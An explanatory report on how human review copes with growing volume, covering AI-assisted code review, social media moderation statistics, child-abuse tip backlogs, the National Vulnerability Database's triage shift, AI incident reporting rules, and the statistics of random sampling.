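Few people had seen the rarer remedies and could vote for them, so the last column understates support for some of them. About three-fifths of those who had seen a block on oversized pull requests put it in their top two, compared with about a third of those who had seen extra people or hours. The comparison is rough because someone who had seen only two remedies had little choice in their top two. Reviewers may also favour remedies that hand work back to authors. Newman and colleagues stress that they measured opinions, not results.

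Of the respondents, 78% said AI review tools had improved the quality of their reviewing. Yet people who used the tools more didn't find it easier to keep up. Those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest reviewers are the most likely to use it. The tools might also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers' total workload from pull requests rose after open-source projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, and that contributors opened many more pull requests in the first month. Anyone can submit code to an open-source project, so the quality of submissions matters as well as their number. In another survey of reviewers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 25.9% called low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers a major problem.

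### Warning signs in ordinary records

A team can look for overload in records it already keeps, provided it counts people and bots separately. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bots made about 38% of the entries in the review log and about half of the comments. The team should also look at its busiest reviewers individually. No study has established a safe value for any of these measures, so the team should compare each one with its level before volume rose.

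Each sign has an innocent explanation, so it helps to read them together. If comments become rarer but waits don't get longer, reviewers may be skimming. If waits get shorter while coverage falls, work is probably bypassing the reviewers. Yu and colleagues found a third pattern among the 400 GitHub reviewers they followed. The reviewers' typical delay before reviewing an AI agent's pull request rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while their comments shrank from 18.6 to 13.5 words per review. Most likely, requests waited longer and then got less attention. The team needs a planted-error test to find out whether reviewers are missing more faults.

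| Sign in the records | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller share of human reviews has a written comment | Reviewers are engaging less with each item | Whether they read carefully and found nothing, or an AI reviewer had already raised the point |
| Time per item falls | Reviewers may be skimming, if the items are as long and difficult as before | How long anyone spent reading, if the record has only opening and closing times |
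| Human coverage falls | More output reaches users without any person checking it | Whether the skipped items were risky, or how well people checked the rest |
| Reviewers override the AI less often, by rejecting or correcting its work | Approval may have become a habit | Whether the AI's work has improved |
| The oldest waiting item gets older | A backlog is building, or nobody wants the difficult items | Overload that reviewers absorb by skimming or skipping, and whether one forgotten item explains the figure |

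## How content moderation handles more material than people can see

Social media companies had more material than people could read long before AI could write it. Software scans everything, and moderators review only the small part that the software or users flag. Their work is similar to overseeing AI because they also check the software's decisions, although people write many of the posts. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires large platforms to publish figures on this work every six months, so moderation is better documented than most kinds of review.

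### The path of one post

Suppose someone in Italy posts a threat against a local politician on Facebook. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes what happens next. Software limits how fast any account can post, to stop bots, and compares the post with material that Meta has removed before. An AI system also judges whether the post breaks a rule, and can delete it, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a human reviewer. Hardly any posts wait for a decision at this stage, but users later appeal the software's mistakes.

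If the post stays up, another user may report it. It then joins the posts that the AI system picked out, and software ranks them all by how serious the harm could be, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. A threat of violence goes near the top, and an insult in a group of 20 people goes near the bottom. When too much arrives, the posts at the bottom are delayed first. A post can wait there until everyone who was going to see it has seen it, and removing it then protects hardly anyone.

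Next, a reviewer who reads Italian decides whether to remove the post and records which rule it broke. Posts can pile up in one language while reviewers in another have time to spare, and difficult cases may wait for a specialist. People check every notice that alleges illegal content, except duplicates. Facebook received about 654,000 such notices from EU users in the first half of 2025 and removed or blocked the content in about one in five cases. The median time to act was 9.2 hours, which doesn't show how long the slowest notices took.

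Platforms also handle some reports faster than others. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that the company cut its median response time to government orders from six hours to three, while the number of orders rose significantly. A platform can keep improving this kind of figure even if ordinary users' reports wait longer.

Finally, a post's author can appeal if Facebook removes it, and the person who reported it can appeal if it stays up. Appeals accumulate when the earlier stages make more decisions, or worse ones. In those six months, users made 2.25 million complaints about removed posts and 1.94 million about reported posts that stayed up. That total of 4.19 million is close to the 4.5 million posts that Facebook removed without automation. Appeals on Facebook and Instagram took a median of 0.9 hours, so most don't seem to wait long.

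### What software removes, and how often it is wrong

Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, and software removed 81% of them. The table uses Meta's figures for five common reasons for removal.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed by software | Complaints per 100 removals | Posts restored per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 4 | 27 |
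| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 14 | 55 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 23 | 17 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 21 | 12 |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 18 | 16 |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 9 | 35 |

The last two columns are approximate because some complaints concern posts that Facebook removed earlier. Spam accounts for nearly half of the removals, and without it the automated share falls to 66%. People still make most removals for bullying and threats, where the same words can be abuse or a joke between friends.

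Complaints about removals for nudity succeed more than three times as often as complaints about removals for bullying. This may be because software makes more mistakes than people do, but people whose holiday photos are removed may also have a stronger case than people who insulted someone. Across all platforms, users appealed 165 million decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act and won 30% of the time, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

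None of these is an overall error rate, because most people never appeal. Meta also calculates the share of automated decisions it later reverses for any reason. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but for Facebook posts it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined figure is probably lower because it includes the huge number of fake accounts that software closes, whose owners rarely complain.

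Mistaken removals can look very rare when they are measured as a share of all posts instead of a share of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people post on Facebook and Instagram. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* shows that the company removes less than 1% of posts. If the true figures were exactly 0.1% and 1%, one removal in ten would be a mistake.

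Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that software removed 93.8% of the 112 million items TikTok took down in the second half of 2025, and that 97.6% of those automated decisions were later confirmed as correct. The other 2.4% comes to about 2.5 million wrongful removals.

Harmful posts that stay up are harder to count. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, looked at 1,400 posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up. It disagreed with the platform in 70% of these cases, Euronews (2026) reports. People bring the cases they feel strongly about, so the rate of disagreement would likely be lower across all reported posts.

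The Appeals Centre also shows how an appeals stage can stall even when it has enough staff. According to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*, it received about 14,000 disputes over suspended accounts in a year but could fully review fewer than 150. It accuses the platforms of stonewalling, and it decided more than 7,300 of them by default. More reviewers wouldn't have helped, because they had too little material to review. Even when a user wins, the platform may not act on the ruling. Dispute bodies ruled against Facebook in 295 of 491 decisions in the first half of 2025, and Facebook carried out the decision in only 32% of disputes.

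### How much each moderator does

TikTok has the most recent figures for both removals and staff. Social Media Today reports that it removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026 and had 3,738 moderators, or about 27,800 removals per moderator. Software made 94.1% of the removals without human review. The other 6.1 million come to about 1,640 per moderator over the six months, or 13 per working day.

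The figure of thirteen removals a day leaves out most of a moderator's work. Moderators also review posts that they leave up, decide appeals and check samples of the software's decisions. A moderator who removes one in ten of the posts they review handles about 130 a day and has a little over three minutes for each, assuming seven hours of reviewing. If they remove one in thirty, they have about one minute for each. The calculation also assumes that every moderator works full-time on EU content, which may not be true.

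The platforms' published figures are a poor guide to how long moderators spend on each item, and Meta's report for Facebook gives neither quotas nor handling times. Paul Barrett of New York University wrote in 2020 that Facebook's roughly 15,000 moderators dealt with about three million flagged items a day. If each moderator worked five days a week, that was about 280 items a shift, or less than two minutes per item. Facebook's chief executive had acknowledged that reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten. At that rate they made at least 300,000 mistakes a day, though nobody published how the error rate changed with speed.

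Total reviewer numbers also hide shortages in particular languages. In 2025, Meta listed 7,932 reviewers of EU languages across Facebook and Instagram, but two-thirds of them worked in Spanish or Portuguese and also covered Latin America. Another 4,600 people worldwide reviewed material that needs no language skills, such as nudity.

| Language | Reviewers | Automated removals of Facebook posts later reversed |
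|---|---|---|
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% |
| Danish | 23 | 16.2% |
| Latvian | 3 | 10.2% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |

Facebook has one German-language reviewer for about every 58,000 users in Germany and Austria, but only one Latvian-language reviewer for every 370,000 users in Latvia. A team of three can't keep one person on duty around the clock, because that takes more than four people working 40 hours a week. If one of the three is ill, capacity falls by a third. TikTok had similar gaps in 2024, with six moderators for Estonian and none for Maltese or Irish (Euronews, 2024).

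Languages with few reviewers don't consistently have higher reversal rates. But a reversal requires someone to notice the mistake, so a low rate in Latvian or Irish could mean that the software works well or that hardly anyone checks its decisions.

### When platforms lose moderators

In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the large platforms sent most of their moderators home, where many couldn't review sensitive material. Moderation capacity fell within days while people kept posting.

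YouTube let its software remove more videos without waiting for a person. By its own figures, it removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from about 6.1 million in the previous quarter. It also reversed about 50% of the removals that users appealed, up from 25%. Facebook and Instagram relied more on people to find posts about suicide and self-harm, so they removed fewer of these posts. Facebook also couldn't always offer users an appeal.

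The lockdowns are the nearest thing to an experiment on losing moderators, though a rough one, because people also spent more time online. Moderation quality got worse quickly because capacity had dropped suddenly, and a steady rise in posts might not have the same effect. The companies could also choose which mistakes to risk. YouTube accepted more wrongful removals to avoid leaving harmful videos up, and later that year it went back to using more human reviewers.

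The recent cuts have been slower and look permanent. TikTok has 3,738 moderators in the EU, 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. Meta's number fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its last two reports, according to Social Media Today, and the company has said it plans to replace moderators with AI systems. The published figures don't show a growing queue at either platform. Social Media Today reports that TikTok reviews 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours, so about one flagged item in nine waits longer.

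Platforms can also reduce the number of posts that need review by loosening their rules. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites an analysis by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 after such changes. Some people will welcome looser rules and others will see more abuse, but the review statistics will look good in both cases.

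The platforms have adapted by giving up on having people review most posts, and have avoided the kind of collapse that an overcrowded hospital risks. We can't tell how much quality they lost, because they publish much more about wrongful removals than about harmful posts they missed. Automation can also fail suddenly, because a faulty filter makes the same error everywhere at once, whereas a tired moderator makes only a few more errors. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta removed by mistake.

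### Child abuse reports and the police

US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find on their services. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, which passes them to police around the world. A platform's software can file millions of reports, but a police officer has to investigate each one that might help find a child.

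NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. Analysts labelled 14.6 million files during the year. Once they have labelled a file, software recognises later copies by a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents. NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

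NCMEC classed 18.8 million reports as referrals, meaning they contained enough information for police to act on. It classed another 4.5 million as informational, because they lacked detail or contained viral images that many people had already reported. These figures add up to more than the total of 21.3 million, so they can't be read as shares of it. More than 10% of companies' reports didn't contain enough information to work out where the offence took place. Even a referral only gives police a starting point for an investigation. About 2 million of the year's reports concerned the United States, and most of the rest went to police in other countries.

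Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* draws on interviews with 66 people in technology companies, police forces and other organisations. Officers were overwhelmed by the number of reports, but the researchers concluded that the bigger problem was deciding which to investigate first. Two reports might each describe someone uploading a single image, with nothing to show that only one of them would lead to a child who is still being abused.

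Automation at the platforms can make this worse. US police can open a reported file straight away if a moderator looked at it before reporting it, but they may need a warrant if software reported it because its hash matched a known image and nobody at the company opened it. Skipping the review saves a moderator a few seconds and some distress, but an officer may then have to spend hours on paperwork.

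Few of the tips that reach a US state lead to an arrest. Indiana's task force received 29,635 in 2025, opened 3,164 investigations and made 499 arrests, WIBC reports. VermontBiz's *AG Clark marks National Child Abuse Prevention Month* reports that Vermont police received 1,082 tips in 2024, completed 293 investigations and brought 41 prosecutions. These ratios don't show how many good leads were missed, because many tips describe no crime police could pursue, and several can concern the same person.

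In Indiana, tips rose by 38% in 2025, while the task force grew by only about 11%, from 470 officers to 520. If both growth rates continued and each tip took as long as before, a unit using 80% of its capacity would reach its limit in about a year. This estimate is rough because it relies on one year of data and some officers may work on these cases only part-time.

Idaho's unit already had a backlog of more than 1,400 tips when Raúl Labrador became attorney general in January 2023, and it had made only 13 arrests in the previous year. Labrador describes a unit in crisis whose investigators couldn't get to tips in time, though he was talking about a predecessor's record. The number of tips also doesn't show how long each had waited.

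A police backlog can turn a gradual overload into a sudden failure, because evidence expires. At the time of the Stanford study, platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and they had often deleted it by the time police asked for more. If a unit can handle 100 tips a week but receives 110, and takes them in order, its backlog grows by ten a week. After two and a half years the backlog reaches 1,300, and a new tip waits 13 weeks, or about 90 days. From then on, officers still handle 100 tips a week, but they get to them too late to obtain most of the evidence that platforms held.

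Congress extended the period to a year in the REPORT Act of 2024. In the example, the unit would then take ten years to reach the same point, even without extra officers. It could also protect the most serious cases by taking them first, but only if it could recognise them.

### What AI-generated material has changed

AI hasn't caused an obvious surge in ordinary moderation. TikTok removed fewer items in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. Its totals for early 2025 (27.8 million) and late 2025 (112 million) aren't comparable, because the later one included comments for the first time. On Facebook, reports of spam fell by about 27% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and reports of bullying by about 30%, according to Social Media Today. On Instagram, reports of terrorist content rose by almost 38%. None of these figures separates AI-generated posts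 from others, so AI could be adding to the load while falling use or looser rules reduce it.

The change is much clearer in reports of child abuse. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. Another count for 2025 is 1.5 million, or 7% of all reports, but it includes 1.1 million from Amazon. Amazon had searched its AI training data and reported possible abuse images without any information that could lead police to a victim or an offender. Without Amazon's reports, the AI-related share is about 2%.

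Even the smaller count is hard to use. NCMEC couldn't tell how AI was involved in about half of the 400,000 reports. Roughly 182,000 reports concerned people who had possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) points out that these are counts of tips, and the number of victims or images may be quite different. In Georgia, reports of AI-generated material rose by more than 3,000%, according to 95.5 WSB's *AI-generated child sex abuse reports surge in Georgia* (2026), but an increase that large usually means the starting number was small.

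Changes in the law had a large effect over the same period. The REPORT Act also required companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) shows that platforms' reports of trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. Someone who looked only at the rising totals could easily attribute to AI an increase that the law had caused.

AI-generated images probably add more to analysts' workload than their share of files suggests. Hash matching spares analysts from looking at the same picture again, but a newly generated picture has no earlier copy to match. Someone also has to work out whether it shows a real child who may need help. Companies do little of this sorting. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies labelled about 11,000.

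Better reports can relieve some of this pressure without more analysts or police. In 2025, more than half of the reports from Amazon's AI services and from xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, didn't contain enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC says both companies' reports improved significantly in the first months of 2026, and more of them now contain information police can act on.

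## Triage and sampling when not everything can be reviewed

*Triage* means sorting items so that limited attention goes first to those that matter most. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is a good case study because its staff tried for years to analyse everything, then openly stopped trying to in April 2026.

### How the National Vulnerability Database fell behind

The database lists security flaws in software and hardware. Each flaw has an identifier from a separate catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so people in the field call the entries CVEs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, copies new entries into the database automatically within about an hour. Analysts then add details, mainly a severity score and a machine-readable list of the affected products. Security software uses that list to identify flaws in the programs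 an organisation runs.

Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), or about 29% a year. Analysts processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports 48,150 new entries that year, so about 115 arrived for every 100 the analysts processed.

However, the backlog began because analysis almost stopped, not because of growth. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that the contractors who analyze entries generally kept up until February 2024, when their contract lapsed. NIST had known since July 2022 that the contractor couldn't compete for the renewal, because a larger company had bought it and only small businesses were eligible. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)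 had also stopped paying about half of the database's costs. The Record's *Amid funding cuts, backlog of unanalyzed vulnerabilities in gov't database is growing* reported that more than 90% of the entries submitted after the cutback had not been analyzed.

NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but training the new team took until November. The backlog stood at about 13,000 entries in June, and NIST promised to clear it by the end of September. That would have taken about 6,200 analyses a month. The analysts never completed more than 5,000 in any month up to the end of 2025, and by then the backlog had passed 27,000.

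The Office of Inspector General estimates that a fully trained team working on nothing else could have processed about 5,300 entries a month. Only about 4,000 a month arrived in 2025, so such a team would have cut the backlog by roughly 1,300 a month. The actual team averaged 3,500, partly because managers also gave analysts other jobs, such as answering emails. NIST might have recovered in 2025 with its existing staff. It had suddenly lost capacity, as platforms did when they sent content moderators home in 2020, and steady growth in incoming work then made it harder to recover.

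The analysts also spent time on work that others had already done. Severity scores and product lists took about 80% of the time they spent on each entry, yet by August 2025 nearly 80% of the organisations that submit flaws were supplying their own scores. CISA had started a similar service in May 2024, and the two agencies had duplicated at least 21,000 tasks by the end of 2025. NIST accepted the inspectors' recommendations but objected that the report neglected NIST's legal duties and the surge of flaws that came with the rise of AI.

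During these years, NIST required analysts to start with the most critical flaws, including those in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using, but it set no deadline. The inspectors considered one working day reasonable, and the analysis came later than that for 34% of the 226 catalogued flaws they checked.

### What NIST stopped doing

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of flaws, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) sets out:

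- flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, a category from a 2021 executive order that includes operating systems, web browsers, login systems, network security products and backup software

NIST still lists all other flaws but labels them "Not Scheduled". Users can email to request an analysis, which NIST will do as resources allow. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one, and it re-analyses a changed entry only if the change matters. NIST also moved the whole backlog of flaws from before 1 March 2026 into "Not Scheduled", none of which were in CISA's catalogue at the time.

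The backlog therefore disappeared from the public dashboard without anyone analysing it. *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability* (Jericho, 2026) reports that the new category then shrank from 123,755 entries on 15 April, more than a third of all CVEs since 1999, to 46,788 on 7 May. On several days it fell by almost 20,000 entries, and Jericho asked where they had gone. NIST had probably relabelled them, since it had announced that it would move entries it deferred in 2025 to another category in batches.

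Users lose little when NIST skips the severity score. Minimus' *What NIST's NVD Changes Mean for Vulnerability Management* reports that submitters provide scores for about 89% of new entries. But they provide standard product identifiers for only about 16%, and CISA stopped producing product lists in December 2024, partly because producing them took so long. A flaw outside NIST's criteria may therefore lack the product identifier that security software needs to find it. Each organisation then has to determine whether it is affected or buy the data elsewhere.

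### Results since April

Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, counted what happened to flaws published between 15 April and 15 June.

| | Entries | Share of all published |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 13,441 | 100% |
| Met NIST's criteria | 8,342 | 62% |
| Met the criteria and analysed by 15 June | 6,759 | 50% |
| Met the criteria but still waiting | 1,583 | 12% |
| Not scheduled | 5,099 | 38% |

The median time to analysis fell from more than ten days in January to under four in May and about two in early June. Most of that improvement came before the new policy, since the median was already under four days in March. The median also leaves out entries still waiting, so it understates the delay. The 1,583 waiting entries equaled about 12 days of new priority work. Bos's company sells data to fill the gaps NIST leaves, so it has an interest in pointing them out.

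Analysts finished about 3,400 of these entries a month, close to their 2025 average. They also worked on some older entries that aren't in the count, but NIST seems to have kept up better by taking on less work rather than by working faster.

The relief may not have lasted. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that in June, forecasters expected about 66,000 new flaws in 2026, because numbers were running more than 46% above their original forecast. The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 by 13 November, or about 9,600 a month. If 62% of them still met the criteria, about 6,000 a month would need priority analysis, more than NIST's analysts had ever completed in a month before the change. NIST would then have to narrow its criteria again or find a faster method. In August it asked the public for ideas on using more automation and AI (Poireault, *NIST Seeks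 Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026).

### How much of the growth comes from AI

KIberblick reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new flaws to people searching code with AI. This is one expert's judgment, and no one records how every flaw was found. Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, accounts for only 442 of the new flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total. Many separate researchers and companies found the rest of the AI-assisted ones.

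Some of the increase does not come from new discoveries. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that GitHub and VulnCheck have both been adding old flaws to the catalogue. There is also more software than before.

AI may also be increasing the time each entry takes. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, attributed growth in the number of product identifiers largely to AI discovery tools (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Matching flaws to products is already the slowest part of an analyst's job, particularly when a product isn't yet in NIST's dictionary.

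Defenders can still ignore most new flaws, but they have more urgent ones to deal with than a year ago. In June, the forecasters argued that the number needing fast action had stayed flat while the total rose sharply, and Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share rated critical has roughly halved. But by November VulnCheck had counted 1,363 exploited flaws for the year, about 1.4% of the total. It describes that share as stable, and since the total has doubled, the number of urgent cases has doubled too. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that Google also found exploitation had grown by almost 100%.

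They also have less time. According to VulnCheck, the median time between when a flaw is published and when attackers are first known to use it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

### Triage in software projects

A program's maintainers receive security reports before they reach any national database, and they also have to work out which ones are true. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's security reports were genuine. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. At the low end, that is an hour and a half of work per report, or about 30 hours for every real flaw.

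AI tools have become much better at finding real flaws since then, so the share of genuine reports may well be higher now. That makes sorting them more worthwhile but doesn't necessarily reduce the workload, because every genuine flaw needs a fix. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, notes that single software updates have recently contained up to 1,000 bug fixes. The count alone doesn't show users how urgently they need to install an update.

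In October 2026, curl began to sort security reports by severity. Its security team now handles a flaw in private only if it is rated high or critical. People report the rest openly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity, so the private queue should shrink to less than a tenth of its former size if reporters rate their findings honestly.

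Someone who underrates a serious flaw reveals it to attackers before there is a fix, which is much worse than wasting a few hours of the security team's time by exaggerating a minor one.

CISA gives US federal agencies a more detailed way to rank flaws. Agencies ask whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether an attack can be fully automated, and whether it gives an attacker partial or full control. The answers determine the deadline for fixing the flaw. In the worst case, the agency has to fix it within three days and check whether someone has already broken in.

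### AI incidents

An AI developer could sort incident reports with similar questions. Suppose a user reports that an AI agent emailed one customer's records to another. The developer would ask whether the agent is still running, whether anyone has been harmed, whether the same thing could happen automatically to thousands of customers, and what else the agent has access to. If all four answers are worrying, someone needs to look at the report within the hour, even if it is badly written.

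Public incident databases also have to select what they record. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit news stories and on editors to accept them and group those about the same event, so the editors' time limits how much it can cover. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to pick incidents out of the news. It can cover far more, but the software's mistakes end up in its data. Both depend heavily on the press, so they miss harms that journalists don't hear about, and a rise in their counts may partly reflect more news coverage.

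Some laws now require companies to report incidents directly. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

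Under deadlines like these, companies submit reports before they have finished investigating. The AI Act allows an incomplete first report, so authorities may have to handle the same incident twice. It also gives them only seven days to take appropriate measures after a notification. If reports multiply, authorities will need their own way of deciding which to read closely, and the experience with child abuse reports suggests that this will be hard when most reports look alike.

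### What to sort by

People often disagree about severity, the obvious basis for triage. The Office of Inspector General had its cybersecurity specialists rate 69 flaws by the standard method, two to each flaw. Both specialists gave the same full set of answers for only eight flaws, or 12%. Their final scores probably agreed more often, since different answers can lead to similar scores. NIST replied that its analysts have months of training and double-check every score. An AI model was about as inconsistent as the specialists.

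Even an accurate severity score may not predict what attackers will do. On 20 November 2026, CISA added four flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under attack. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) lists three with a score of 9.8 out of 10 and one with 6.5. An organisation that fixed only flaws scoring 7 or more would have left the fourth open. That flaw also had an identifier from 2025, so anyone who sorts by severity must revisit low-ranked items when new evidence arrives. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends adding data on exploitation, exposure and business impact.

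Sorting by *reversibility* means reviewing first the items whose effects nobody can undo. A bank can correct a letter with the wrong balance, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster, so a reviewer should check the payment before it goes out and can check the letter later. This method fails when an action only looks reversible. An agent that accidentally publishes a customer's medical record can delete it within a minute, but someone may already have copied it. Many mistakes can be reversed only for a limited time. If customers have 30 days to dispute a charge and the backlog reaches 40 days, reviewers won't see any wrong charge in the queue until it's too late to dispute.

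Reviewers can also start with the items least like those they have seen before. This *novelty* sorting saves a lot of work when most items are copies, as it does for analysts of child abuse images. But a fraudulent invoice may differ from last month's genuine one by only a digit in the account number, which would put it at the back of the queue. A fault that reviewers approve once can also pass unseen in every later copy. Conversely, AI can reword routine items until they all look new. Novel items also tend to take longer to review, so the most novel 10% may need far more than 10% of the hours.

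Another option is to review the items the AI system is least confident about. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists as a known weakness of language models that they often misstate their confidence. If a system is confidently wrong about a certain kind of case, this method keeps those cases away from reviewers.

In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company accounts, and was told how often the system that drafted them made mistakes. When the stated error rate was a tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. With the true rate, it let none through. The test used a single AI model, so people might react differently.

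Lijo also calculates how much time reviewers lose by misjudging an AI system's reliability. If finding an error takes five minutes on average and the system makes errors often enough, a reviewer who thinks the system is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per document, mostly because missed errors cause trouble later. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about seven minutes on unnecessary checking. So when the sorting signal is doubtful, reviewing too much is usually better than reviewing too little, as long as there is capacity.

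All four methods rank items one at a time, so they can miss harm caused by several items in combination. For example, two agents might each make a harmless-looking change to the same customer's account, and the two changes together might lock the customer out.

Triage also catches a smaller share of dangerous changes as volume grows, even if the sorting doesn't change. Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 of the 10,000 code changes made each month, and 100 of the 10,000 are dangerous. In Meta's illustration of its risk score, the riskiest 10% of changes included 60% of those that cause incidents. At that rate, about 40 dangerous changes would go unreviewed. If the volume doubles, there are 200 dangerous changes and reviewers can check only the riskiest 5% of all changes. Suppose that 5% includes 45% of the dangerous ones. Then 110 go unreviewed, nearly three times as many as before. The number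 of dangerous changes missed rises faster than volume, but there is no threshold at which triage stops working.

### Random sampling and the rule of three

To learn how often its triage is wrong, an organisation has to check some lower-ranked items as well as the highest-ranked ones. Choosing the lower-ranked items at random lets it estimate how many faults the rest contain.

Suppose a fraction p of items are faulty. The chance that one randomly chosen item is fine is 1 − p, so the chance that n of them are all fine is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, that chance is just under 5%. A reviewer who checks 3,000 random items and finds no faults can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. In general, n clean checks support an error rate below about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.)

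The total number of items doesn't appear in the formula, so three thousand clean checks support the same limit for a million items as for a hundred million. Similarly, a cook can judge well-stirred soup from one spoonful, whether the pot is large or small. This makes sampling attractive when AI output grows much faster than the number of reviewers.

The result depends on a few conditions:

- The items have to be a random selection from everything the claim covers. A sample of English letters gives no information about Polish ones, and an organisation that wants the same guarantee for each of ten languages needs 3,000 checks in each.
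- The AI system has to stay the same. After a model update, earlier checks may no longer apply.
- Reviewers have to notice the faults. If they catch only 80%, then 3,000 clean checks support a limit of 0.125%, and the organisation needs 3,750 to get back to 0.1%. A planted-error test can supply the detection rate.
- The sample has to be clean. If reviewers find one fault in 3,000 items, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

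The rule also shows how much checking is needed to justify dropping routine review. In Lijo's example, checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below 0.85%, so an organisation would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error before it could stop. If it found even one, it would have to check more.

NIST could use the same method to test its new criteria. It could choose 300 at random from the 5,099 flaws it left unscheduled in the first two months and analyse them fully. That would take about three days at the rate its analysts were working. If none of the 300 deserved priority, NIST would probably have wrongly skipped less than 1% of the 5,099, or fewer than about 50 flaws. If several did, NIST would know that its criteria were too narrow and could see what kind of flaw they were missing.

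Organisations can also combine triage with random sampling. Suppose an office gets 10,000 items a month, reviews the riskiest 500 in full, and checks a random 95 of the other 9,500. If it finds one fault among the 95, its best estimate is 100 faults among those 9,500. But the true number could plausibly be from about 3 to 540, so the office should pool several months of samples before it changes anything.

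### What a clean sample can't rule out

An error rate below 0.1% can still allow many faults. The table shows how many faulty items could remain after different numbers of checks that find no faults, assuming each check takes half an hour.

| Clean checks | Reviewer-hours | Highest error rate still plausible | Faulty items that allows in 1 million | Faulty items that allows in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
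| 300 | 150 | 1% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 15,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 150,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 1,000 |

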